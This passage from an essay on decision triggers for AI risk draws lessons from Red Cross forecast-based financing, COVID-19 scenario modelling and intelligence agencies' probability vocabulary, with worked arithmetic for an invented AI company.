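The interval between reviews adds to the lead time. If the company looks at the forecast every three months, the probability could pass the threshold the day after a review and nobody would act on it for a quarter of a year. For its next model, the company might plan like this:

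- nine months for the programme
- up to three months until the next review
- one month to decide
- two months as a safety margin in case the work overruns

The company should therefore begin watching the forecast at least 15 months before release. Monthly reviews would reduce this to 13 months, which is worth some expense because forecasts are usually less accurate further ahead. The company should also hold an extra review after any major surprise, such as a rival's model unexpectedly passing a test.

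### How the Red Cross acts on forecasts

Humanitarian agencies have used rules like these for about a decade. Before that, they had often received good warnings and done little. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues recall that warnings came eleven months before the 2011 famine in southern Somalia. The humanitarian appeal had only 47% of the money it sought during several months of urgent warnings, but it had more than its full original request within two months of the declaration of famine.

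Forecast-based financing arranges the money before the warning comes. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) explains its system in *Practical Information for National Societies on Forecast-based Financing* (2022). A national Red Cross or Red Crescent society writes an early action protocol for one hazard, stating the forecast that will trigger action, what staff and volunteers will do, and the cost. If the IFRC approves the protocol, it guarantees the money for five years. Under the 2022 rules a protocol could cost up to 500,000 Swiss francs, of which the society could spend up to 65% on preparations and stored supplies before any trigger.

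The IFRC accepts in advance that some of the money will go on disasters that never come. It calls this policy "no regret" and assumes that communities will still benefit from the help. If the lead time is longer than three days, the protocol should include a stop mechanism, and a society that halts its action returns only the money it has not spent.

Each action needs its own limit on false alarms. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes a project in Uganda in which disaster managers estimated how many times out of ten they would be willing to act in vain. They settled on about half the time for three actions: distributing water containers and purification tablets, digging drainage trenches, and moving food to high ground. They dropped evacuation because about a quarter of them would not accept a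 single false alarm for it.

The Uganda team also matched each forecast to the time the action takes, four days for the trenches and seven for the food, and recorded how long each action would protect people. Trenches last about 90 days, so digging them still counts as a success if the flood comes a few days after the forecast date. Similarly, if the AI company's safeguards will remain useful for two years and the dangerous capability appears in the next model instead of this one, the company started early but did not waste its money.

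#### The Bangladesh floods of 2020

Bangladesh's protocol for floods on the Jamuna River has two stages. IFRC (2021) summarises the version that the Bangladesh Red Crescent revised after using it:

| | Getting ready | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 15 days | 5 days |
| Trigger | At least a 50% chance that the river's flow will exceed its one-in-five-year level for three days | A forecast that the water will stay at least 0.85 metres above the danger level for three days, about a one-in-ten-year flood |
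| Response | Volunteers identify the households most at risk | Cash grants, boats for evacuation and first aid |

The IFRC set aside 259,432 Swiss francs for automatic release when the triggers were met, and about 90,000 more for supplies and yearly preparations. It expected two in five alarms at the "getting ready" stage to be false.

The protocol's first big test came in June 2020. According to IFRC's *Early action to save lives in Bangladesh amid severe flood forecast* (2020), a global model put the chance of a one-in-ten-year flood above 50%, and the national five-day forecast confirmed the danger. The Red Crescent sent about $53 each to 3,789 households 24 to 48 hours before the first flood peak.

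In *Effects of anticipatory humanitarian cash assistance to households*, Gros, Pronti and colleagues later surveyed 222 of these households and 222 similar ones that the programme had lacked the money to reach. Among households that received a warning, 27% of those with the grant evacuated adults, compared with 11% of those without. Households with the grant lost 9% of their cows and calves, compared with 22% for households without it, and fewer had to borrow money (44% compared with 56%). But the grant did not noticeably reduce the number of families that cut back on meals, and people who received it did not return to work any sooner.

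This is good evidence that the money helped, although the researchers matched similar households instead of choosing recipients at random, and asked people to recall events from half a year earlier. It is weaker evidence for acting on a forecast, because the study did not compare the grant with an equal payment after the flood. Some of the benefit may have come simply from having $53 more.

The Red Crescent also learned that its lead time was too short. It had expected ten days to prepare and got eight. The revised protocol therefore moved the preparation alarm to 15 days ahead and lowered its threshold from a one-in-ten-year flood to a one-in-five-year flood, but left the threshold for paying out the cash unchanged. An AI company that found its preparations running late could likewise lower the threshold for the first step without making the full programme easier to trigger.

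#### When the second trigger did not come

The Red Crescent's "getting ready" stage began on 9 July 2024, and volunteers collected details of about 5,800 households, according to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2025). On 14 July the forecast showed the water falling, so the committee in charge withheld the cash. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Operations Update#1* (2026) puts the unspent money at 248,188 francs, so the halted activation used only about 4% of the sum set aside for action.

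The two stages saved money, but the protocol did not serve people well that month. Floods affected 5.1 million people in northern Bangladesh between 3 and 8 July, before the first alarm (IFRC, 2024). In September the IFRC appealed for 7.5 million francs to help flood victims across the country. A threshold set for the worst floods will miss lesser ones that still do great damage. A company that sets its trigger for catastrophic misuse of AI should likewise expect to miss lesser misuse that still does great damage.

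The IFRC's record with a simpler type of protocol is mixed. Its *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers five activations, and the disaster came in three of them. Two false alarms in five would be acceptable under the Ugandan rule. More worryingly, in two of the three disasters, the activation came much closer to the event than planned. Guaranteed money was also late in Djibouti, where it arrived seven days after the official notification and the national society had to begin with its own funds. An AI company should therefore check that the safety team can spend the $5 million on the day the trigger goes off.

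Preparing to act on a forecast may matter more than the payment the forecast triggers. *When does forecast-based insurance benefit?* examines insurance that pays out when forecasters expect a drought. It attributes most of the gains to the help countries received in building the capacity to act early, and recommends that help in many cases even without the insurance.

AI companies and governments can copy the Red Cross's practice of fixing the trigger, lead time, money and acceptable false alarms in advance. The forecasts will be harder to copy, because meteorologists can check years of river forecasts against actual river levels, while nobody has comparable records for dangerous AI models. Evidence about AI models can also be hidden, so a closer comparison is the protocol the Red Cross wrote in Colombia for people whom armed groups drive from their homes. Its triggers include official documents,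 but the IFRC found that these were sometimes late or suppressed because of the armed groups' influence. An AI company that wants to avoid a pause might likewise delay an unwelcome test report, so a trigger should also specify what happens if the report does not arrive.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The break-even rule works best when losses are large but limited. Suppose starting late risked a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. A $40 million programme would break even if the probability of that loss were one in 2.5 million. Almost every published forecast of AI catastrophe is far above that probability, and no track record could show whether a forecaster can tell it from one ten times smaller. Abaluck accepts that even a modest risk of extinction could justify shutting down development.

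With losses this large, the rule can also justify conflicting precautions. It could support pausing because the model might be dangerous, and also speeding up development because a less careful rival might build it first. The probability of danger isn't enough to choose between them, so decision-makers have to compare how much each precaution would reduce the total risk, including any new risks it creates.

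Disagreement about the probability is easier to handle. Suppose one respected forecaster gives 3% and another gives 30%, and the company has no reason to trust either more. It can calculate how much each option would cost above the best choice if either forecaster were right:

| Option | Extra cost if 3% is right | Extra cost if 30% is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $0 | $25 million |
| First step | $2 million | $0 |
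| Full programme | $34 million | $5 million |

The first step costs at most $2 million more than the best choice, so the company can take it without resolving the forecasters' disagreement. With estimates of 3% and 90%, however, the first step would cost $55 million more than the full programme if the higher estimate were right, so the company would have to find out why the forecasters disagreed.

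Some industries avoid putting a price on disasters by setting a limit on their probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites an American aviation standard that the probability of a catastrophic failure should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. It also cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant each year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

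The company could turn such a limit into a trigger. In the earlier example, a dangerous model without safeguards had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the law allowed each model at most a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, the company would have to start the programme when the probability of a dangerous model exceeded 1%, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A limit of one in a million would lower the trigger to 0.01%. Both limits are illustrations taken from the nuclear industry, and a government might well want a stricter one for disasters that could kill millions.

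AI companies seldom state such a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they most often use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, without directly expressing the likelihood and severity of harm. This way, they don't have to defend a probability that they cannot measure well. But a company that allows the release of models below a capability threshold still accepts the remaining risk, and outsiders cannot see how large that risk is.

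Freese argues in *The Threshold Problem* (2026) that deciding how much risk other people must live with is a political judgement, and points out that the person doing the calculation may have billions invested in continuing. She is right that no calculation can supply the limit, but a calculation can show what is in dispute. The invented company's choice between 20% and 2% depends entirely on whether it counts $1.8 billion of harm to other people, and those people have a strong claim to a say in it. A legislature could set the limit on their behalf and leave each company to work out the forecast level and lead time needed to stay within it.

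## Using scenarios where probabilities are weak

Decision-makers without a probability they trust can still ask what each option would lead to under different conditions, as pandemic modellers often do. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, distinguish forecasts, which estimate what will happen, from scenario projections, which estimate what would happen under stated conditions. A modeller might project that hospital admissions will peak at 400 a day if schools stay open and a new variant takes over. That projection could be sound even if the schools close.

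A hospital manager rostering nurses for next week needs a forecast. The American COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which modellers set up in April 2020, covered only the next one to four weeks, because beyond that too much depends on how people behave and which variants appear. A health ministry planning winter vaccinations has to look further ahead, and modellers can help only by making assumptions about behaviour and variants.

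Scenario projections often include probabilities, such as a range that should contain the true number of admissions 95% of the time if the scenario's conditions hold. The modellers make no claim about how likely those conditions are.

### Restrictions that switch on and off

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, simulated the COVID-19 epidemic in Great Britain and the United States. The model placed individual people in households, schools and workplaces. It assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. If governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour, which the researchers called unlikely, the model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. Demand for intensive care would peak at more than 30 times the supply.

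The best of the milder policies combined isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s away from other people. This combination would halve deaths but still need at least eight times the available beds. To stay within capacity, the whole population would have to reduce its contacts, possibly until a vaccine arrived 18 months or more later.

To allow some relief, Ferguson and colleagues tested a trigger. Distancing and school closures would start when the number of new COVID-19 cases in intensive care exceeded a set level in one week, and stop when it fell to a quarter of that level. Isolation and quarantine would continue throughout. The results for Great Britain were:

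| Weekly intensive-care cases that start the restrictions | Deaths over two years | Peak intensive-care beds needed | Share of time with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

The country could provide about 5,000 beds, which would just have been enough even with the highest trigger, 400. But the lowest trigger would have prevented about 30,000 more deaths, with roughly seven more weeks of restrictions over two years. If each infected person infected 2.6 others instead of 2.4, the country would need 5,600 beds at the peak with a trigger of 400, but only 3,400 with a trigger of 200. A government could therefore reject the 400 trigger without knowing exactly how contagious the virus was.

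Britain locked down a week after the report came out, but the government did not adopt the on-off rule. Nobody can check the figure of 510,000 deaths, because the conditions it assumed never occurred. *Modelling intensive care unit capacity under different epidemiological scenarios* offers a partial check of similar triggers in three Western European countries in late 2020. Actual demand for intensive care stayed within the range of the scenarios, but none of the governments acted at an exact threshold, so the result supports the range more than any particular trigger.

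### Austin's alert system

Austin, Texas, adopted a numerical rule for COVID-19 restrictions in May 2020. It had four stages, from blue, with few restrictions, through yellow and orange to red, a stay-at-home order. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe how they chose the levels. The indicator was the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions. They preferred it to case counts, which rise when more people get tested, and to deaths, which come weeks after infection.

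They counted a day in each stage as ten times as costly as a day in the stage below. A computer then searched for the levels with the lowest total cost that kept the city within its 331 intensive-care beds in at least 95% of 300 simulated epidemics. Using data up to October 2020, it arrived at 10 daily admissions for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. Yang and colleagues tested these levels and some alternatives on 300 new simulations:

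| Rule | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, triggered by admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, triggered by admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| French rule, triggered by the share of intensive-care beds in use | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard rule, triggered by new cases | 42 | 0% |

The French rule did worse than the four-stage rule on both counts. Patients reach intensive care some time after they catch the virus, so when the beds are 60% full, many more people who will need a bed are already infected. Without orange, one of the intermediate stages, the city would have had to spend about seven more weeks in red.

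The 95% figure was based on the assumptions that people would comply and that the number of beds would stay the same. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues reran the analysis and found that the orange and red levels should start earlier. The city didn't announce the change until admissions began to rise, for fear of undermining public trust, but it left time to prepare people before the new levels took effect.

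Austin went into red on 23 December, and intensive-care use peaked just below 200 beds on 12 January. The original levels would probably have triggered red too late. Red lasted 48 days, longer than the median of 14 days in the earlier simulations, which had assumed more beds. By late March the county had reported 73 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. Austin differs from the rest of Texas in many ways, so the alert system may explain only part of that gap.

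### Four scenarios at a time

Between February 2021 and November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub produced 16 rounds of projections looking up to a year ahead. In each round, four to nine teams modeled the same four scenarios, nearly always in a two-by-two design. In the ninth round, for example, the teams projected the epidemic with and without vaccinations for children, and with and without a hypothetical new variant. Officials could then compare the two vaccination policies under the same assumption about the virus. Later rounds informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022.

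A projection can be wrong because its assumptions did not come true or because the model was poor, so Howerton and colleagues examined the two separately. The scenario designers usually tried to choose one value below the true one and one above it, and they succeeded for 14 of the 19 factors that the evaluators could check. But unanticipated variants made the assumptions of seven of the 14 published rounds obsolete, after 22 weeks on average. The hub withheld another round because Omicron appeared before its release.

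When the assumptions were close to reality, the hub's combined 95% ranges contained the actual number of weekly cases 79% of the time, compared with a median of 40% for individual teams. Combining the teams' projections therefore helped a lot, although the ranges were still too narrow.

The hub's central projection correctly identified only 24% of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when a trigger most needs to go off. The projections sometimes failed even when the assumptions were good. In two rounds, the assumed values for the Delta variant's transmissibility fell on either side of the true value, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, partly because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast.

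These results suggest the projections are unsuitable as automatic triggers. They may still have been good for comparing policies, because that depends on the difference between two scenarios, not the exact number in either. Howerton and colleagues did not test the projections for that use.

The designers learned from the variants they had not anticipated. From the thirteenth round onwards, every set of scenarios allowed for a new variant that could evade immunity, and events did not make those scenarios outdated in the period the researchers could evaluate.

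### The British dispute over Omicron

In December 2021 British ministers had to decide whether to add to Plan B, a set of mild restrictions that included masks and working from home. Omicron was spreading much faster than Delta, but nobody knew how often it would put people in hospital. On 15 December the government's modelling committee, SPI-M-O, projected that deaths under Plan B would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day.

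Four days later, a statement by the chairs of SPI-M-O (2021) compared further options. A University of Warwick team varied Omicron's severity from 10% to 100% of Delta's, along with the strength and start date of new restrictions. A short lockdown would cut total admissions by only a little over a tenth, mainly by delaying them. But starting early would leave time to find out whether the restrictions were strong enough. The chairs declined to give the scenarios probabilities and warned that ministers would have to decide before the main uncertainties were resolved.

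Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, use a simple model to explain why early data revealed so little. Let *r* be the epidemic's early growth rate, *ρ* the average time a person stays infectious, and *S* the share of people who can catch the virus at the start. The largest share infected at any one time is:

[*S* / (*rρ* + 1)] × [*rρ* − ln(*rρ* + 1)]

Early case numbers can be used to estimate *r* but not *ρ* or *S*. Suppose *r* is 0.4 a day, so infections double in less than two days, and half the population can catch the virus. If people stay infectious for seven days, 19% of the population will be infected at the peak. If they stay infectious for half as long, 11% will be, although the two epidemics look the same at first. The number of hospital admissions also depends on severity, which was unknown.

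On 18 December Fraser Nelson, then the editor of *The Spectator*, questioned the committee's chair, Graham Medley, on Twitter. Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model" (Nelson, *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*). He added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision. Nelson objected that ministers might never see an equally plausible scenario in which they could safely do nothing. He cited the bank JP Morgan, which had adjusted one set of projections for a milder Omicron and found that hospitals would probably cope.

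That set came from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), which did assume that Omicron was as severe as Delta. But Warwick had already presented scenarios in which Omicron was 20% as severe, as Keeling and Dyson record. Medley and other modellers pointed out in The Spectator's *SPI-M modellers* (2021) that some groups had included a milder virus. Even at 20% severity, Warwick's model projected that daily admissions in England would peak at between 3,000 and 9,000 without further restrictions.

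Officials influenced which policies the groups modelled. LSHTM headed some of its slides "Requested control measures" and noted that measures starting on 28 December would come too late to help much in most runs. On 22 December, *Warwick Omicron Modelling* (Dyson and Keeling, 2021) compared Plan B with two stronger sets of restrictions, each with two start dates and three end dates. It makes sense for officials to choose the policy options, since they know what the government can do, but they should not choose the range of uncertainty, because they also need to know when they can safely do nothing.

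In *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, Freedman defended the modellers against the charge of exaggeration. He thought they had shown that restrictions would make a significant difference, but not that the country needed them. He blamed parts of the media for reporting worst-case scenarios as predictions, and asked modellers to publish explanations when their numbers turned out wrong.

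Ministers added no major restrictions in England, and deaths peaked at around 285 a day, less than half the bottom of the projected range. Keeling and Dyson give four reasons. People were infectious for a shorter time than with Delta, Omicron was about half as severe, and the booster campaign peaked at over 850,000 doses a day. Fourth, and arguably most important, people became more careful in mid-December. Neither group had modelled voluntary changes in behaviour, as the table of assumptions in the SPI-M-O statement showed. Some people may have stayed at home because the projections frightened them, which would have made the projections less accurate.

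Denmark's modellers published two Omicron scenarios on 17 December 2021, one with the same severity as Delta and one with half, without knowing which to believe. Camilla Holten-Møller, who led the group, told a House of Commons committee in March 2022 that they compared both with actual data on 6 January. The milder scenario fitted better, so they knew which one to believe within three weeks of publishing them.

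### A scenario table for an AI decision

A team facing an AI decision can put its options on one axis and levels of the main uncertainty on the other. The levels should fall both above and below what experts expect, and at least one should be mild enough to make waiting sensible. Each assumption needs a number and a date, because nobody can check a phrase such as "rapid progress" afterwards. The team should also decide in advance what evidence would make it drop a scenario.

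Take the invented rule for biological AI tools from the discussion of indicators. A developer whose tool predicted dangerous mutations with 70% accuracy had to restrict it to vetted researchers, and the government began building the vetting system when a tool reached 50%. A scenario table can test whether 50% is early enough. Suppose that the best tool is now at 40%, that the vetting system takes 12 months to build, and that accuracy rises by either 1 or 2.5 percentage points a month:

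| | Slow progress: 70% in month 30 | Fast progress: 70% in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Start building now | Ready in month 12, 18 months early | Ready in month 12, just in time |
| Start when a tool reaches 50% | Ready in month 22, 8 months early | Ready in month 16, 4 months late |

The 50% trigger works if progress is slow and fails if it is fast. The government can see this without estimating how likely each scenario is, and it can also work out when to check which one is happening. After two months, the best tool should be at 42% if progress is slow or 45% if it is fast, so a sufficiently precise test could rule out one scenario. If the test showed fast progress and the government started building the system then, it would be two months late instead of four.

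If the tool were already at 55%, both scenarios would be obsolete, and the government should start building at once. The government should also discard the table if something the table doesn't cover changes the problem, as new variants did for the hub. For instance, if a general chatbot learned to make the same predictions, vetting the users of specialised tools would do little good.

### Planning without prediction

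Popper, Lempert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Forecasts and decisions* that when uncertainty is too great for good forecasting, success should be measured by better decisions, not better predictions. They recommend using methods for "decision-making under deep uncertainty" to find plans that work acceptably in many possible futures, instead of the best plan for the most likely one.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) applies this idea to governments. It notes that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the country expected roughly the right kind of disaster, but its preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which would exclude many AI risks.

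In their method, a "capability" is something a government can do, such as containing an AI model by cutting off its computing power. They collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, so that the scenarios cover a wide range. They then ask whether each capability would be useful in each scenario, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects.

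A government can then choose a rule that suits it, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, or those that are irreplaceable in the worst ones. In a small pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When only decisive effects counted, mobilising institutions fell almost to the bottom and containing deployed models came first. All but one of the capabilities generally needed to be prepared in advance. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, mostly on its own judgement, so these rankings are at best illustrations.

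*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) presents a guide that recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and keeping the ability to adapt. These aims are sensible when nobody can say which harm will come first, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide which vulnerability to reduce first.

A forecaster can reply that planners who refuse to state probabilities still use hidden ones. Suppose one capability helps in 20 of 28 scenarios and another in 10. Ranking them by these counts treats every scenario as equally important, and adding a dozen scenarios in which only the second helps would reverse the order. Mengesha and colleagues accept that choosing scenarios implicitly weights them. They mention that 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list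 of capabilities officials drew from them. They also concede that their method shows what a government should be able to do, but not when it should invest.

The chair of the House of Commons committee pressed Medley on the same point. He argued that ministers have to choose, and that without an educated guess from experts they must rely on an uneducated one. Medley replied that the modellers' guesses might be only 10% better than other people's, and that ministers would focus on whichever scenario the experts favoured. When the chair suggested that modellers must know more than lay people about what was likely, Medley said, "Quite possibly, but we have not tested that."

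The evidence on Omicron's severity gives Medley's caution some support. On 23 December, government advisers saw one study in which Omicron's risk of hospital admission was 20% of Delta's and another in which it was 65–89%, depending on how its researchers divided the data. Keeling and Dyson later estimated 49%. An expert who had told ministers that either early result was the most likely would have misled them.

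Medley was right to refuse to single out one scenario, but an expert could still have given ministers a wide range of probabilities or spread the probability over several scenarios. Forecasters can also keep score to test whether their guesses beat other people's.

Scenarios can reduce the forecaster's task to a question that matters for the decision. In the vetting example, suppose that each month the system stands ready before anyone needs it costs $1 million, and that a four-month gap would do $50 million of harm. Starting now, rather than waiting for 50%, wastes $10 million if progress is slow and saves $50 million if it is fast. Starting now is therefore worthwhile if the probability of fast progress is above 10/60, or about 17%.

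A free and reliable test after two months would raise this break-even to about 29%, assuming that halving the gap also halves the harm. Two forecasters who put the chance of fast progress at 40% and 70% would not need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates are above the break-even. Popper and colleagues suggest that forecasting and planning under deep uncertainty could benefit each other, and this is one way they could.

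### What pandemic planners have that AI planners lack

Austin's officials could count hospital admissions every day, whereas AI companies test their most advanced models much less often. The companies could count suspicious requests daily, but those counts would depend on how thoroughly they looked, just as COVID-19 case counts depended on testing. AI has no obvious equivalent of a hospital admission, which is frequent, closely linked to serious harm and fairly hard to overlook.

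Epidemiologists also know that infections spread through contact and that an epidemic slows when fewer people remain to infect. Yang and colleagues could fit their model to months of local hospital data before relying on its percentages. AI planners can extend trends in test scores, but they have no comparable model of how a new capability turns into an attack. If they ran 300 simulations, a result such as "95% safe" would mostly reflect the guesses they had put in. For most AI decisions, a small table with visible assumptions conveys the uncertainty more honestly than an elaborate simulation.

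Repeated waves gave pandemic modellers a chance to improve. The American hub did badly in two rounds on Delta and better in a later one, once its teams knew more about the variant. AI planners can similarly learn how fast capabilities advance from frequent model releases, but they have no series of AI catastrophes to learn from.

An on-off trigger also requires a reversible response. Austin could impose its strictest measures in December and relax them in February. An AI company can similarly tighten and relax limits on who may use a model that runs on its own servers. Publishing the model's weights is irreversible, so that decision needs a trigger that goes off before the weights are released.

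## Stating likelihood and confidence so that readers understand them alike

If a trigger is set at 35% and the forecaster writes "unlikely", the chief executive has to guess whether the trigger has been met. The forecaster needs to give a number, or a word that both of them take to mean the same number. American intelligence agencies found out in 1951 how badly words for likelihood can be misunderstood.

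### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered that he personally put the chance at about 65%. This jolted the official, whose staff had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

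The board had agreed on a phrase but not on the probability it meant. This was the 29th estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether his colleagues had only seemed to agree for five months. A gap that wide would matter to the invented AI company, which should take its $5 million first step if the chance of a dangerous model is 20% and start the full $40 million programme if it is 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to fix the problem. They began with eleven phrases and looked for numbers to match, but decided that neither the evidence nor the readers could support such fine distinctions. They ended up with five:

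- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent's office reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. When officials insisted on figures that nobody could estimate, the office labelled the results as assumptions for planning. It once printed a warning in red across tables of such figures, in case someone separated the tables from the text. Modellers whose scenarios are reported in newspapers as predictions might consider printing a similar warning.

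A few copies of the chart went up on office walls, but many of Kent's colleagues laughed at it or ignored it, and he gave up on an official vocabulary.

Early in 1961, ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed forces, assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that they had privately agreed on about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said they had expected readers to take "a fair chance" as "not too good". President Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed.

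The phrase was probably only partly to blame. In the same memorandum, the Joint Chiefs warned that success would depend on a sizeable uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that their information about the exiles' fighting ability was second- or third-hand. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* shows that they were judging an earlier plan, for a landing near the town of Trinidad. The 30% figure comes from a book published in 1979, not from the memorandum. If the memorandum had stated 30%, Kennedy might still have gone ahead, but he would have known the odds.

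### The American and British scales

American analysts now have an official scale much like the one Kent gave up on. It appears in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the British equivalent, the "probability yardstick".

| American terms | American range | British term | British range (approximate) |
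|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
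| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales mostly agree, but an American analyst can call a 42% chance "unlikely" while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". The British scale also leaves gaps between its bands and has no term for exactly 50%.

Neither scale was designed to trigger decisions. The invented company should start its full programme when the probability is above 35%. On the American scale both 30% and 40% are "unlikely", so the chief executive could not tell from the word which side of the threshold the forecast is on. The British scale happens to give them different words. A company that wants to use words should set the boundaries between them at its own action levels, which here are 5% and 35%.

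Kent also noticed that in the lower half of his chart, a reader who sees a 30% chance described as "improbable" will probably take a more negative view than the writer intended, even though a 30% chance of something important is highly significant. He also pointed out that an event "almost certain" not to happen still has an appreciable chance, perhaps 5%, of happening. When the event is a disaster, stating the chance that it will happen is safer than reassuring readers that it probably won't.

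### Likelihood and confidence

Probability is how likely an event is, and confidence is how well supported that estimate is. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. The UK Government adds that the rating can show how susceptible a judgement is to change, which decision-makers can use.

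Suppose two forecasters each put the chance that a model is dangerous at 80%. One has studied several trials of nearly identical models and expects no new result to move her estimate by more than a few points. The other has seen one test of a half-trained version. Results from a fuller trial are due in three weeks, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that they will raise his estimate to 95% and a 20% chance that they will cut it to 20%. His forecast is still 80%, because 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%, but he should say that his confidence is low.

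At 80%, the company should start the full programme, which costs $40 million. If the trial cut the estimate to 20%, the first step would be enough, at an average cost of $25 million. Waiting for the trial would therefore lower the average cost to 0.8 × $40 million + 0.2 × $25 million = $37 million. A company relying on the less confident forecaster should wait if losing three weeks would cost it less than $3 million. With the more confident forecaster, it would gain nothing by waiting.

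A very high probability is hard to reconcile with low confidence. A 2019 paper from the American National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst who judges, with low confidence, that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow, and calls this judgement nonsensical. The arithmetic above shows why. A forecaster's estimate should equal the average of what he expects to believe after the next piece of evidence, so someone who says 98% can think there is at most a 4% chance that the evidence will bring him down to 50%.

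American agencies have struggled to keep likelihood and confidence separate. A 2007 directive told analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term, and agencies then used different criteria. Policymakers complained of confusion when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence, and ODNI has banned this since 2015. The 2019 paper found that the confusion had continued and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

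As Friedman and colleagues point out, an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 American election included a guide to fourteen probability terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers cannot tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable, or equally probable but supported by weaker evidence.

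A confidence label matters less than the explanation that goes with it. British analysts have to say where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For a company with a deadline, "low confidence, because we have tested only a half-trained version, and results from a full trial are due on 22 January" is much more useful than "low confidence" alone.

### What readers take the words to mean

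An official scale helps only if readers know it and use it. The best evidence comes from climate science, where the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines "very likely" as above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. One group of 65 had no guidance, and another of 67 could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time.

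Only 3% of readers without the table, and 6% of those with it, gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%. This test is strict, since a reader who answered 85–99% would fail it. But nearly a third of readers without the table put even the top of their range for "very likely" below 90%, and about half put even the bottom of their range for "very unlikely" above 10%. Readers interpreted these strong terms as closer to the middle of the scale, which made clear warnings and reassurances vague.

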